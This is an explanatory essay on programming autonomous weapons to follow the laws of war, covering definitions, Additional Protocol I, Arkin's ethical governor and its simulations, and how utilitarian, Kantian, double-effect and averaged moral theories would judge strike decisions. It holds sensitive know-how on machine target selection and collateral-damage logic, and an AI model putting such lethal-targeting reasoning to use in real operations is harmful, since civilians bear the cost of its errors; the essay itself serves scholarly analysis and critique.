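# Encoding ethical rules in military robots: methods, difficulties and the choice of ethical theory

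## Military robots and the rules they would have to follow

A military robot, or autonomous weapon, is an armed machine that selects and attacks targets by itself after a person has switched it on. Since the mid-2000s, engineers and philosophers have tried to write the moral and legal limits on killing in war as rules or calculations that a program can carry out. Supporters hope such weapons will break the laws of war less often than soldiers do, but critics doubt that a program can apply those laws at all, because so much of them depends on terms that sensors don't measure, such as "excessive" and "feasible".

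### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, can select and engage (attack) targets with no further action by an operator, and this is the usual definition. Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that acts as guardian of the laws of war, uses much the same test. In September 2026 a group of government experts, meeting under a UN weapons convention, agreed on similar wording for lethal systems, adding that the weapon can attack in a way that results in loss of life. The group's chair explains in a United Nations transcript that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended.

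These weapons "select" a target only in the sense that a program compares sensor data with a stored description and attacks when the match is close enough. In a chapter for UNODA (2017), the UN's disarmament office, Ronald Arkin, the American roboticist who started much of this work, describes machine autonomy as handing over decisions to a machine that a human has programmed in advance, which does not involve free will. Britain's defence ministry once used a stricter definition, reserving "autonomous" for systems able to understand higher-level intent, and could then state that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Hardly any existing weapon would meet that definition, so it is not much use for judging the ones that armies have.

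The pilot of a remotely piloted drone watches the video from the ground, picks the target and fires. This puts a human "in the loop", so the drone is not an autonomous weapon, even if it flies parts of its route by itself. A human "on the loop" supervises a machine that can do some of this alone, and can step in. With a human "out of the loop", nobody needs to act once the machine is running. The line between the last two is blurry. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on these weapons, gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its zone. A commander can switch it off, but could hardly react fast enough to correct it.

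Some autonomous weapons have been in service for decades. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun on US Navy ships that shoots down incoming missiles, and Israel's Iron Dome intercepts rockets. Both can select and engage targets on their own, so both meet the Pentagon's definition. So does a landmine, on Lundgren and Wood's reading, which is one reason they find the definition too broad. Phalanx and Iron Dome pose a much smaller moral problem than a machine that has to distinguish a soldier from a farmer, or detect that the tank it has found is parked beside a school. Iron Dome sorts objects by features such as direction and speed, which is close to a stimulus-response reaction, and a rocket has nobody inside it.

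Several weapons in 2026 do more than Phalanx. Israel's Harpy, a drone that crashes into its target, can circle an area even if nobody knew of a particular target there beforehand. It compares radar emissions with a library of enemy air-defence signatures, dives on a match, and breaks off if the radar goes silent. The SPICE-250, an Israeli glide bomb, learns the appearance of target types before a strike and matches them against its camera image. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, describes both in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026).

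The war in Ukraine has supplied cruder examples. On July 6, 2026, a small Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student and two other people in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Andrew E. Kramer reported for *The New York Times* that an experimental AI system was guiding it, with no human pilot. According to Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, experts believe these were the first deaths that Russia has caused with no human in the loop. The headline calls the drone fully autonomous, but how much it chose is less clear. The Insider reported that operators had sent it to a particular gas station, and that its software, trained to recognise propane tanks, picked a target only on the last stretch. This is close to the line drawn by the UN experts, who count a weapon as autonomous if people set only a category of target and the system finds the members, but not if people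 chose the specific target.

On the Ukrainian side, Syzov (2026), in a Ukrainian-language report based on *New Scientist*, reports a drone developer's account of a test near Bakhmut about two years earlier. The drones lost contact with their operators when they entered a set area, then searched for targets and attacked by themselves. The developers say that destroyed vehicles and dead Russian soldiers were later found there. This whole account comes from the manufacturer. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists at the talks in November 2026 said such weapons had been used in select instances but not widely deployed.

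### The law, the orders and the morality behind them

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the core of its rules on distinction and proportionality as binding custom.

Article 48 states the general duty of distinction, which is to attack only combatants and military objectives. Article 51 forbids targeting civilians except while they are taking a direct part in hostilities, and bans weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. Article 52 defines a military objective as an object that makes an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Article 50 requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one.

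Proportionality concerns civilians whom an attacker expects to harm but does not target. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the expected civilian death, injury and damage would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The article sets no numerical limit on civilian harm and no ratio for weighing it against military advantage. The test is what the attacker could expect beforehand, regardless of the actual outcome.

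Article 57 covers precautions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, and must choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. They must also warn civilians where circumstances permit. When they can choose between targets of similar military value, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

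These duties are hard to apply to a weapon that finds its own targets. Sari splits verification into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, classifying the target legally, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was classified. An operator can decide before launch that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, but the question of whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van (Sari's example) arises only later, perhaps when the operator is out of contact. Sari concludes that the machine has to do part of the legal work.

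The ICRC disagrees, holding that only humans may judge lawfulness and that, when they activate a weapon, they must be satisfied that every strike it might make will be lawful. Sari replies that nobody can verify a target before the weapon has found it. That seems right, but it shows only that someone or something must check targets after launch, not whether a program can do so well.

Rules of engagement are orders from a military authority about when and how its forces may use force in a particular operation. They cannot authorise what the law forbids, and they are often stricter than the treaties. For example, a unit may have to hold its fire until someone shoots at it, or ask headquarters before it uses artillery near a town. Programmers may find these rules easier to work with than treaty articles because they tend to be more concrete, but they change from mission to mission, so a robot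 would have to load them afresh each time.

Just war theory is the tradition of moral thought on when war is justified and how armies may fight it. Arkin treats it as the agreed ethical basis of humanitarian law. A robot on a mission would only have to deal with the part about conduct, since whether the war is just is a matter for the people who start it.

An act can satisfy both law and orders and still be wrong, so a robot that checked only for legality could act wrongly. For example, an enemy soldier bathing in a river, unarmed and far from the fighting, remains a combatant and a lawful target if he has not surrendered and is not wounded. On the usual reading, the law allows a patrol to shoot him even if it could capture him without risk and his death would make no difference to the war, though some lawyers dispute this. Most people would probably call the shot wrong, and some soldiers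 in that position have held their fire. The philosopher Michael Walzer collected several such accounts in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977).

Moral theories give different reasons why the shot is wrong. Utilitarians judge an act by its total consequences for everyone affected, and here a man dies for no gain. Deontologists judge an act by whether it keeps or breaks a duty, such as a duty not to kill without necessity. Virtue ethicists judge an act by the character it expresses, and would ask whether a just and humane soldier could fire. All three can condemn this killing, but they disagree about other cases, so a programmer has to know which theory the code is supposed to follow.

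### Where the project began

In July 2006 Arkin, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, began a three-year project with money from the US Army Research Office. Arkin (2009), in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, the final report, gives it two aims. One was to find out what soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and the public thought of robots that kill. The other was to build an artificial "conscience", software that keeps a robot's actions within the laws of war and the rules of engagement. (The ethical governor, a component that checks each proposed lethal action before the robot takes it, came out of this work.)

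In an online survey by Arkin's team, 56 percent of respondents found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life. Two thirds wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers, and 59 percent thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical. The typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology, so the results are weak evidence about public opinion anywhere. Still, even this robot-friendly group wanted robots to meet a standard higher than the human one, and higher than the engineers were aiming for.

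*Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a report for the US Office of Naval Research, explicitly adopts the lower aim. Following Arkin, it aims for a robot that breaks the laws of war and the rules of engagement less often than people do, rather than a perfectly ethical one. Lin and colleagues thought this a low standard, given how often soldiers break these rules, but a very important one to reach. The work was urgent because Congress wanted a third of ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015, yet the Pentagon's 2007 long-range plan for unmanned systems did not contain the word "ethics".

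Arkin thinks robots could behave more ethically than soldiers, mainly because a robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier at a checkpoint who cannot tell whether an approaching driver is a bomber has to weigh the driver's life against his own, and fear pushes him towards shooting. A robot can wait, move closer, or let the bomb destroy it. It also feels no anger, so it will not take revenge for dead comrades. Arkin adds that people under stress bend new information to fit what they expect, which may have contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Engineers could build robots without that weakness, and with sensors better than a soldier's eyes. A robot working alongside soldiers could also record what they do and report it.

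Reporting matters because soldiers often keep quiet. According to *Warfare*, up to 45 percent of soldiers and 60 percent of Marines would not report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. The figures appear to come from the Army's Mental Health Advisory Team, which surveyed US troops in Iraq in 2006 and found that 55 percent of soldiers and 40 percent of Marines would report a member of their unit for this. "Would not report" is probably too strong, since some of the rest may have been unsure. The survey also measured attitudes during a very violent period of one war, not the number of crimes.

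So there is room for improvement on human conduct, and robots would lack some of the causes of atrocity. But they would not necessarily kill fewer civilians, because they fail in ways that soldiers do not. The drone at Zaporizhzhia felt no fear or anger, yet it killed three people after failing to steer around a building. It also could not object to being sent to a gas station. Robots lack pity too, which sometimes saves lives, as it did for some of Walzer's soldiers. Arkin's claim was about future machines, and in 2017 he thought that ethical software for the battlefield was likely a decade or two away. He also listed the obstacles: ethical rules are abstract, their terms mean different things in different contexts, and they often conflict.

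Several steps are therefore needed to get from a moral theory to a decision about whether to shoot. The theory explains why civilian lives count. A rule turns that explanation into an instruction, such as Article 48's command to attack only military objectives. A condition restates the rule as something a program can test, such as whether the object belongs to a listed class of military vehicle. Evidence from sensors and intelligence makes it more or less likely that the condition holds. If the target passes, the program must weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage before deciding whether to attack, hold fire or call a human. An error at one step can undermine the later ones. For example, even a careful weighing of civilian harm is of little use if an ice-cream van has been misidentified as a rocket launcher from the camera images.

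## Choosing an ethical theory before writing the program

Designers must choose a moral theory before writing the program because the theory determines what information the robot must collect. Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025) note in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* that each theory needs its own representation of the situation. If a robot's software stores only the number of people likely to die, it cannot work out whether an attack uses some of those people as a means to an end.

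Programmers can write part of the software before anyone picks a theory. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer et al., 2020) surveys 48 ethical machines and calls some of them "configurable", meaning they can run several theories and whoever installs them chooses one. HERA, a software library for ethical reasoning, can also run several. But according to *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), people have to build HERA's models of cause and effect beforehand, and the machine cannot revise them when circumstances change. A configurable system only postpones the choice of theory. Leaving ethics out of the software doesn't avoid the choice either, because a weapon that attacks every match with its target library, without checking who is nearby, is built as if bystanders' lives had no value.

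### What a program would do under each theory

A utilitarian program would take in the available actions and a forecast of how each would affect everyone. It would add up the good and bad effects of each action and pick the one with the highest total. Someone has to decide what counts as a good effect and how far ahead to look. For example, if a robot could protect either a school or a larger nursing home, counting lives could favor the nursing home, while counting years of healthy life could favor the school.

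A Kantian program would test the principle behind an action. Immanuel Kant, the 18th-century German philosopher, held that people should act only on principles they could will as a universal law. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) turns this into a formal logic. The program takes an action, its purpose and background facts about causes and effects. It replaces the named people with variables, so that everyone with the same purpose does the same thing, then checks whether the action would still achieve its purpose. In Olson's example, Karli plans to get travel money from her friend Jan by falsely promising to repay it. If everyone who needed money did this, Jan wouldn't believe the promise, so the program forbids the plan.

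A programmer who chooses Kant's ethics must also choose how to interpret his test of whether everyone could act on a principle. On the logical reading, a principle fails if the action would become inconceivable when everyone did it, as promising would if everyone promised falsely. On the teleological reading, it fails if it conflicts with purposes that rational beings have by nature. On the practical reading, it fails if the action would no longer achieve its purpose when everyone did it. Olson adopts the practical reading, partly because the logical one cannot rule out murder on its own, since killing doesn't depend on any convention and remains conceivable however many people do it. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022), which puts Kant's test into theorem-proving software, defends the choice of Kant only on the ground that his theory is the most natural to automate. That is a sensible reason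 to choose a theory for a research project, but a poor reason to use it in a weapon.

The verdict also depends on how the programmer describes the action. In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim imagine an ambulance driver who turns on the siren to get to a meeting. "I will use the siren when I am late to see my boss and traffic is heavy" passes the test, because so few drivers are in that position that the city would not crack down on siren misuse, but "I will use the siren whenever it is important to be on time" fails. Hooker and Kim would test the most general description that is still true to the driver's reasons, but a human has to find it. A military programmer would have the same trouble deciding whether a robot's principle is to fire on this house or to fire on any house with civilians in it.

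The British philosopher W. D. Ross thought that people have several prima facie duties, such as keeping promises, helping others and not injuring them, and that each holds unless a more important one overrides it. Michael and Susan Anderson built health-care software on this idea. In one of their cases, which Hooker and Kim discuss, a patient refuses medicine that would make them slightly more comfortable, and the system has to decide whether to notify an overseer. The Andersons score each option on avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. Notifying scores (0, 1, −2) and not notifying scores (0, −1, 2). Medical ethicists supply the right answer, which in this case is not to notify, and a learning program searches for a principle that fits all such answers.

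People supply the moral judgements, including the list of duties, the scores and the model answers, and the program generalises from them. Hooker and Kim also object that the scores don't scale to large numbers of people. If violating one person's autonomy brought one point of benefit to each of 10,000 people, the penalty would have to be −10,001 to prevent it, although −2 was enough when only one person stood to gain. This would be a serious flaw in a weapon, since people often justify attacks by the number of lives they expect to save.

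Just war theory is the most widely accepted framework for judging the use of force. A program that followed it would take in the target's status and the expected civilian harm and military gain, then classify the attack as permitted or forbidden. The theory does not specify how much harm is excessive or which permitted attacks, if any, to carry out.

Virtue ethics probably gives the programmer the least guidance. *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (2018) proposes a formal method that uses learning. Such a program could learn the traits of admirable people from their conduct and apply them to new cases, but somebody has to decide who is admirable. Lin and colleagues nonetheless think virtue ethics may be the most viable approach for military robots, because virtues depend on roles. A good robot soldier would be fierce towards enemies, kind towards comrades and reliable in telling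 them apart. But judging virtues only by role leaves open the moral question of whether the role is worth filling well, and Lin and colleagues recognise that a weak conscience might then count as a virtue in a hitman.

### One commander, two attacks

Suppose an enemy commander is about to order a bombardment that will kill 50 civilians. The commander is in a house with four civilians. A robot can prevent the order by destroying the house, which would kill all five people. In a second case, the commander is out of reach in a bunker, and the four civilians are the commander's relatives, who live elsewhere. If the robot kills them, the commander will abandon the order. In both cases, the forecasts are certain and nothing else would stop the bombardment.

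A utilitarian program that counted lives would approve both attacks. Five people die if the robot destroys the house, four if it kills the relatives, and 50 if it holds fire. If the commander's life counts the same as anyone else's, killing the relatives is slightly better than destroying the house. A utilitarian could object that the commander would survive to order another bombardment, or that killing families would encourage other armies to do the same. But these objections depend on further forecasts, which in some wars would favor killing the relatives.

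A program with an absolute ban on knowingly killing civilians would refuse both attacks, and 50 people would die. It would still refuse if the bombardment threatened 5,000. Enemies could also exploit the ban, since any commander who kept a civilian nearby would be safe.

The doctrine of double effect separates the two cases. It comes from Catholic theology, and sometimes permits a harm that a person foresees but does not intend. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, state it as conditions that a program can check. The action must not be forbidden in itself. Its good effects must outweigh the bad by more than a set amount, γ. The agent must intend only the good effects, and the bad effects must not be the means to them. (They add that the agent must wish the situation were different, but leave this condition out of the code because it is so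 hard to formalise.)

To tell a means from a side effect, the program deletes everything in its model that mentions the people or things involved in the harm, then checks whether the good effect still follows. If it deletes the four civilians in the house, the strike still kills the commander and prevents the bombardment, so their deaths are a side effect. In the case of the four relatives, the commander has no reason to abandon the order once they are deleted, so their deaths are a means and the program blocks the attack. If each civilian life counts as one point and the commander's as none, the strike on the house has a net benefit of 50 − 4 = 46, which passes if γ is 20 but not if it is 50.

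Many people would probably agree with the doctrine here. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite experiments in which people's judgements of similar dilemmas followed it whatever their ethical views. But somebody still has to make moral choices when writing the code, including what value to give γ. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes another version, in which the total of good and bad effects only has to be above zero, so a strike that killed 49 civilians as a side effect of saving 50 would be permitted. Somebody also has to decide which acts are forbidden in themselves. If knowingly killing civilians is one of them, the program refuses both attacks, as it would under the absolute ban.

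Even the wording of the harm can change the verdict. If the programmer records it as "four civilians die in the house", the test also deletes everything about the house, including the fact that the commander is inside. The strike then no longer prevents the bombardment in the model, so the program classifies the deaths as a means and blocks the attack. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their definition becomes less intuitive when two events involve the same objects. Better causal models could probably fix this, but programmers would notice the error only if they already had a view about which verdict was right.

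Kantian programs would not all treat the commander case the same way. Kant also held that people must never treat anyone merely as a means. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) implements this rule in HERA, and the rule would count against killing the relatives. Whether it also counts against the strike on the house depends on what "means" covers, which the user of the software has to specify. Olson's test might forbid both attacks, but for the odd reason that they would stop working if every army used them, because commanders would hide their relatives and move out of their houses. The verdict would depend on a forecast of how commanders would react, and the deaths of the four civilians would play no part in it.

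### Who gets to choose

The political scientist Ross Bellaby thinks no programmer can avoid such choices. *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* (Bellaby, 2021) argues that the choice of framework, its interpretation and the values a program treats as good or bad are all "normatively loaded", so someone has to answer for them. The commander case supports this. Choosing between utilitarianism and double effect decides whether the relatives die, and interpreting double effect means setting γ. The program's values also determine whose lives count. Bellaby points out that an impartial program would have to value a foreign civilian as highly as a citizen of the country that built it, which the army using it may not want.

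Bellaby doubts that a programmer could rely on just a few principles that nearly everyone accepts, such as a right to life. A program that protected only physical safety might keep everyone safe by locking them up. Adding liberty or privacy would prevent that, but every added value gives people more to disagree about.

Bellaby goes further, adding in a parenthesis that choosing any one theory is "already an act of domination by the programming authority", because many theories reflect a particular cultural heritage. The article does not develop this remark, which as it stands would also apply to every law and every army's training. These all impose values that some people reject, but few would call all of them domination. The charge is more convincing if it is about power, because the people in the house have no say in how a foreign army programs its robots and no way to challenge the result.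 That is also true when the army sends soldiers, but soldiers differ from each other and can refuse an order, whereas one piece of software could apply the same disputed judgement in every attack of a war.

### Ways to avoid picking one theory

Averaging over theories appeals to people who doubt that any single one is right. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) summarises Bogosian's argument that, with so much disagreement about ethics, a judgement based on just one theory is unlikely to be correct. The usual proposal is to maximise "expected choiceworthiness". Each theory *i* has a credence *C*ᵢ, a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, and a score *W*ᵢ for each action. For each action, the program multiplies *C*ᵢ by *W*ᵢ for every theory and adds up the results. It then picks the action with the highest total.

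Suppose utilitarianism scores the attack on the relatives at −4 and holding fire at −50, while the absolute ban scores the attack at −X and holding fire at 0. A program that gives both theories equal credence attacks if X is below 46 and holds fire if X is above 46. Neither theory determines X, because neither implies how many deaths would be as bad as one broken duty. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, suspect that utilitarianism and deontology may have no common scale.

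A theory in which the programmer has almost no confidence can determine the robot's choice if its scores are much larger in magnitude than those of the other theories. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a firefighting robot with 99 percent credence in utilitarianism and 1 percent in deontology. It can save a collapsed person in the room on the right, or try the room on the left, where there is a 50 percent chance that four people are trapped. Left scores −1 and right −2 under utilitarianism, while left scores −10,000 and right −1,000 under deontology. Weighted by credence, the totals are −100.99 for left and −11.98 for right, so the robot goes right, even though utilitarianism favours left.

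Szabo and colleagues propose, among other remedies, replacing the average with a weighted median. This stops a theory with tiny support from deciding the outcome, but if there are only two theories, the median follows whichever has more than half the credence. A programmer who was 51 percent confident in utilitarianism would build a robot that killed the relatives, and the other 49 percent would make no difference. Ecoffet and Lehman instead use a voting system in which each theory gets an equal budget of votes, which the program then weights by credence. In one version, an action that does not rank first under any theory can never win, even if it is the best compromise. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every deterministic voting rule of this kind has some such defect, so the designer has to decide which defect is tolerable.

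The weights may also need to change with the situation. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that utilitarianism should count for less when a robot lacks the time or computing power to forecast well. This makes sense for a battlefield. But if the weights differ between actions, the program can reject an action that every theory prefers. For example, one theory might score actions A and B at 10 and 9, while a stricter theory scores them at 2 and 1. If the stricter theory gets 90 percent of the weight for A but 10 percent for B, A totals 2.8 and B totals 8.2. Szabo and Modgil don't think this is necessarily a mistake, but a designer would have to decide whether to accept it.

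Averaging forces the designer to state these assumptions openly, and it can restrain the extremes of a single theory. The designer still has to choose the credences, and Ecoffet and Lehman suggest basing them on the designer's own beliefs or a survey of stakeholders.

A designer who uses a survey to make the choice of theory more democratic still has to decide whom to ask. Polling only the country that deploys the robot leaves out the people in the house. The answers also depend on the questions. Szabo and Modgil observe that researchers usually collect moral judgements with simplified scenarios, and that people might judge differently if they knew of a further option. Some people reject every theory on offer because they don't want a machine to decide at all, and a poll about which theory to install would not record that view. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of opinion in nine countries,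 measures it with statements such as that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

Lin and colleagues assume that American robots would follow the US military's code of ethics, since the alternative is to program in another nation's morality. This is realistic, and an army does at least answer to a government. But that doesn't make the code right, and other armies could say the same about theirs. Lin and colleagues add that a robot with a narrow task needs only the rules for that task, so nobody has to settle all of ethics first. That would help on many missions, but the theories disagree even about the commander case, which involves only one robot and one decision.

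Adopting the law is the best of these options. Weapons have to comply with it anyway, and states have agreed to much of it but not to any philosopher's theory. Lin and colleagues recommend the laws of war and the rules of engagement as a "proxy" for morality. In the commander case, the law forbids a deliberate attack on the relatives. It treats the commander as a lawful target, so whether the strike on the house is legal depends on proportionality. These verdicts are close to those of double effect, so the law isn't neutral between theories, because it rejects both an absolute ban and a simple count of lives. The agreement of states is a good reason to accept that position, although the people in the house have not agreed to it.

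Bellaby argues that the law is also not detailed enough to serve as a program, because it often sets limits on what people may do and relies on their judgement within those limits. The law gives no figure for excessive harm, so somebody has to decide whether four civilian deaths in the house are too many. It also isn't obvious that saving 50 civilians counts as a military advantage. And somebody has to decide whether the robot should carry out an attack that is lawful but pointless, such as shooting the soldier who is bathing in the river.

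## How the ethical governor turns the laws of war into constraints

Under Arkin's ethical governor, a robot may shoot the soldier bathing in the river only if its orders require it to. Arkin built a prototype with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan, and they published a description in 2009. They named the system after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within safe limits. The robot's governor sits between the software that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out.

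According to Communications of the ACM's *Ethical Robots*, the army paid $300,000 for the whole project, less than Arkin had received for any earlier Pentagon work, and Arkin did not know whether the Pentagon would ever use the result. The prototype controlled a drone's weapons in a simulator. The project is worth studying because Arkin and colleagues published enough detail for a reader to follow one decision from start to finish.

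### From a proposed attack to a permitted one

When the drone's control software proposes an attack, a module called the evidence generator turns the sensor data, the mission orders and any outside intelligence into short logical assertions. An assertion might be that the target is inside a kill zone (an area where the orders allow attacks) or that it is close to a cultural landmark. The module posts these assertions on a shared list, the "blackboard", and rebuilds the list for every proposed action. One assertion is that the drone has identified the target with enough certainty. Arkin and colleagues assume that sensors will be able to identify targets accurately.

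Each rule is a record containing its type (prohibition or obligation), its origin, a description for human readers, a switch that turns it on or off, and a logical formula. Rules from the laws of war are stored in long-term memory, and the design requires "two-key permission" to change them. Rules of engagement are kept in short-term memory, which operators can reload for each mission.

The governor then compares the rules with the assertions. It starts with the prohibitions. The formula of a prohibition is true if the attack would break the rule, so every one of these formulas must be false. Next come the obligations, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged", and at least one of them must be true. With prohibitions *f*₁ to *f*ₘ and obligations *o*₁ to *o*ₙ, an attack can go ahead only if

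(not *f*₁ and not *f*₂ … and not *f*ₘ) and (*o*₁ or *o*₂ … or *o*ₙ).

If either half fails, the governor blocks the attack and the drone resumes its mission. The governor sends the planning software the name of the rule that blocked the attack, so that the software or a human commander can look for another option. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot tells friendly forces to take the target prisoner.

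An attack must violate none of the prohibitions, because each is a separate limit. An attack that spares a hospital is still forbidden if it takes place outside the mission's boundaries. Obligations are reasons to attack, and only one needs to apply. Requiring all of them would make no sense, since an order to attack convoys and an order to attack tanks may never apply to the same target.

Requiring at least one obligation makes holding fire the default, so a drone with no orders loaded would never shoot. This is stricter than the law, which permits many attacks that nobody is obliged to make, including the one on the bathing soldier. But the soldier's safety then depends entirely on how the orders are worded. If they include "enemy soldiers must be engaged", the governor would allow the drone to kill him.

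The default is less cautious where information is missing. If nobody has marked a hospital on the map and the sensors don't recognise it, no assertion about a hospital reaches the blackboard. The formula that protects hospitals then presumably comes out false, and the governor treats the rule as satisfied. A safer program would distinguish between evidence that no hospital is nearby and a lack of information about whether there is one.

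### The search for a less harmful strike

An attack that passes both tests goes to the collateral damage estimator, which chooses the weapon and the release position. The estimator starts with the most effective weapon and tries every release position from which that weapon would destroy the target. It discards positions that would break a prohibition. For each remaining position, it estimates the "carnage", which covers damage to buildings and casualties among civilians, enemy fighters and friendly forces, and it keeps the position with the lowest figure. If that figure is too high for the importance of the target, the estimator tries the next weapon. If no weapon passes, the governor blocks the attack.

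Arkin and colleagues gave the weapons made-up statistics. Against a small convoy, a GBU-12, a 500-pound bomb, is 90 percent effective and can harm civilians within 2,000 feet. A Hellfire missile is 20 percent effective and can harm civilians within 20 feet, and the chain gun is 2 percent effective and can harm them within one foot.

The estimator stops at the first weapon that passes, so it doesn't necessarily find the least harmful strike. If the bomb would kill two civilians and this is acceptable for the target, the program never checks whether a Hellfire would kill none. A commander might still choose the bomb, given how often the missile fails in these figures, but Article 57 requires attackers to choose weapons with a view to minimizing civilian harm, which is hard to do without comparing them.

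A table determines how much harm is acceptable. It combines the target's "military necessity", on a scale from 1 to 5, with four levels of collateral damage:

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| 2 | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| 3 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| 4 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
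| 5 (highest) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Arkin and colleagues call these values purely hypothetical, so the table isn't a proposal about how many civilians an army may kill. But better values wouldn't fix some of its problems. The table doesn't specify how many deaths separate "low" from "medium", which is part of the wider difficulty with proportionality. "High" has no upper limit, so at level 5 no amount of collateral damage blocks an attack.

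The table also applies to one attack at a time. A drone could carry out 20 strikes in a day, each with low collateral damage, and the governor would never add up the damage. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) similarly criticises governors in general for judging single actions or short plans. It proposes keeping a running total, called "mechanical guilt", of how far a machine's behaviour has departed from acceptable limits.

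### Two simulated attacks

Arkin and colleagues describe two test scenarios in detail. In both, the drone flies a set route with four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs, looking for enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks. The researchers set the drone's control software to propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to block.

In the first scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The governor's rules class the cemetery as a cultural landmark and prohibit attacks on targets near such landmarks. That prohibition applies here, so the governor blocks the attack without considering any weapon.

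In a similar case in Afghanistan in 2006, CBS News reported that US forces watched a group of Taliban in a cemetery, probably at a funeral, and considered attacking. NBC News claimed that army officers wanted to fire missiles from a Predator drone, but that rules of engagement against attacking cemeteries prevented them.

In the second scenario, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition applies to the convoy, and the order to engage convoys creates the obligation to attack. The estimator rules out positions from which a GBU-12 would damage the hospital. It also rules out positions from which the bomb would damage the apartments, because a target of this importance justifies only limited harm. It then finds a position that spares both buildings, and the governor allows the attack, although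 people in the taxi may die.

The estimator searches over weapons and release positions, but it doesn't consider waiting. A human pilot might have followed the convoy until it was clear of the taxi. Whether the attack is allowed also depends on the necessity level. If the harm to the taxi counts as low, the attack would pass at level 2 or 3, but if it counts as medium, only level 3 allows it. Officers would therefore have to use the scale more consistently than Arkin and colleagues do. They give targets in the area a level of 2 and call this "relatively low", then call it "moderate" when they discuss the convoy.

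These simulations show that the parts of the governor work together. The governor found the relevant rule in one case and a less harmful release position in the other. The simulations can't show how often it would be right, because the same people wrote the rules, designed the cases and decided the correct answers, and because the drone identified its targets correctly. They also didn't compare the governor with soldiers, so they provide almost no evidence for Arkin's claim that robots could obey the laws of war better than people do. Testing that claim would require many cases written by other people, some with wrong or missing information, and military lawyers to judge the decisions of both robots and soldiers.

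### What the cultural property rule lost in the code

Arkin and colleagues print the full record of the rule that blocked the cemetery attack. Its description prohibits attacks on cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art and science. Its formula is

TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark.

The description covers attacks on the property itself, but the formula covers attacks on any identified target near it. *Cultural Property (Rules 38–41)* (2012), part of the ICRC's study of customary law, gives a rule closer to the description. Armies must take special care to avoid damaging religious, artistic, scientific, educational and charitable buildings and historic monuments, unless these are military objectives. They must not attack property of great importance to a people's heritage unless military necessity imperatively requires it.

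Enemy soldiers standing beside a museum can be a lawful target, as long as the expected damage, including damage to the museum, is not excessive. But the governor would block every attack on them, even one with the drone's chain gun, which according to the prototype's figures damages structures only within half a foot.

The formula also leaves out the exceptions and their conditions. If a sniper fires from a medieval bell tower, the tower may become a military objective, and an army may attack it if no feasible alternative offers a similar advantage. Under a 1999 protocol on cultural property, an officer commanding at least a battalion must normally make the decision, and must warn the enemy before the attack if circumstances permit.

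It is doubtful that an ordinary cemetery is legally cultural property. In the Afghan case, NBC attributed the restraint to rules of engagement, but the prototype's record lists the laws of war as the rule's source. The source affects who can change the rule, because a commander can relax an order for a particular mission, but changing a rule in long-term memory requires two keys.

The prototype handles hospitals better than cemeteries. The convoy was close to a hospital, but the governor still allowed the attack and only excluded release positions from which the bomb would damage the building. There is no obvious legal reason to protect a cemetery based on its distance from the target but a hospital based on whether the blast would reach it.

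Arkin and colleagues could defend the broad rule as a safety margin. A robot that wrongly holds its fire near a church usually does less harm than one that wrongly bombs it. Armies also simplify this part of the law by putting important sites on "no-strike" lists. During NATO's 2011 air campaign in Libya, planners loaded such a list, partly compiled by civilian experts, into their target database. But a no-strike list protects only the sites themselves, and people can revise it. The broad rule also bans attacks on anything nearby, which would give enemy forces a good reason to camp beside churches.

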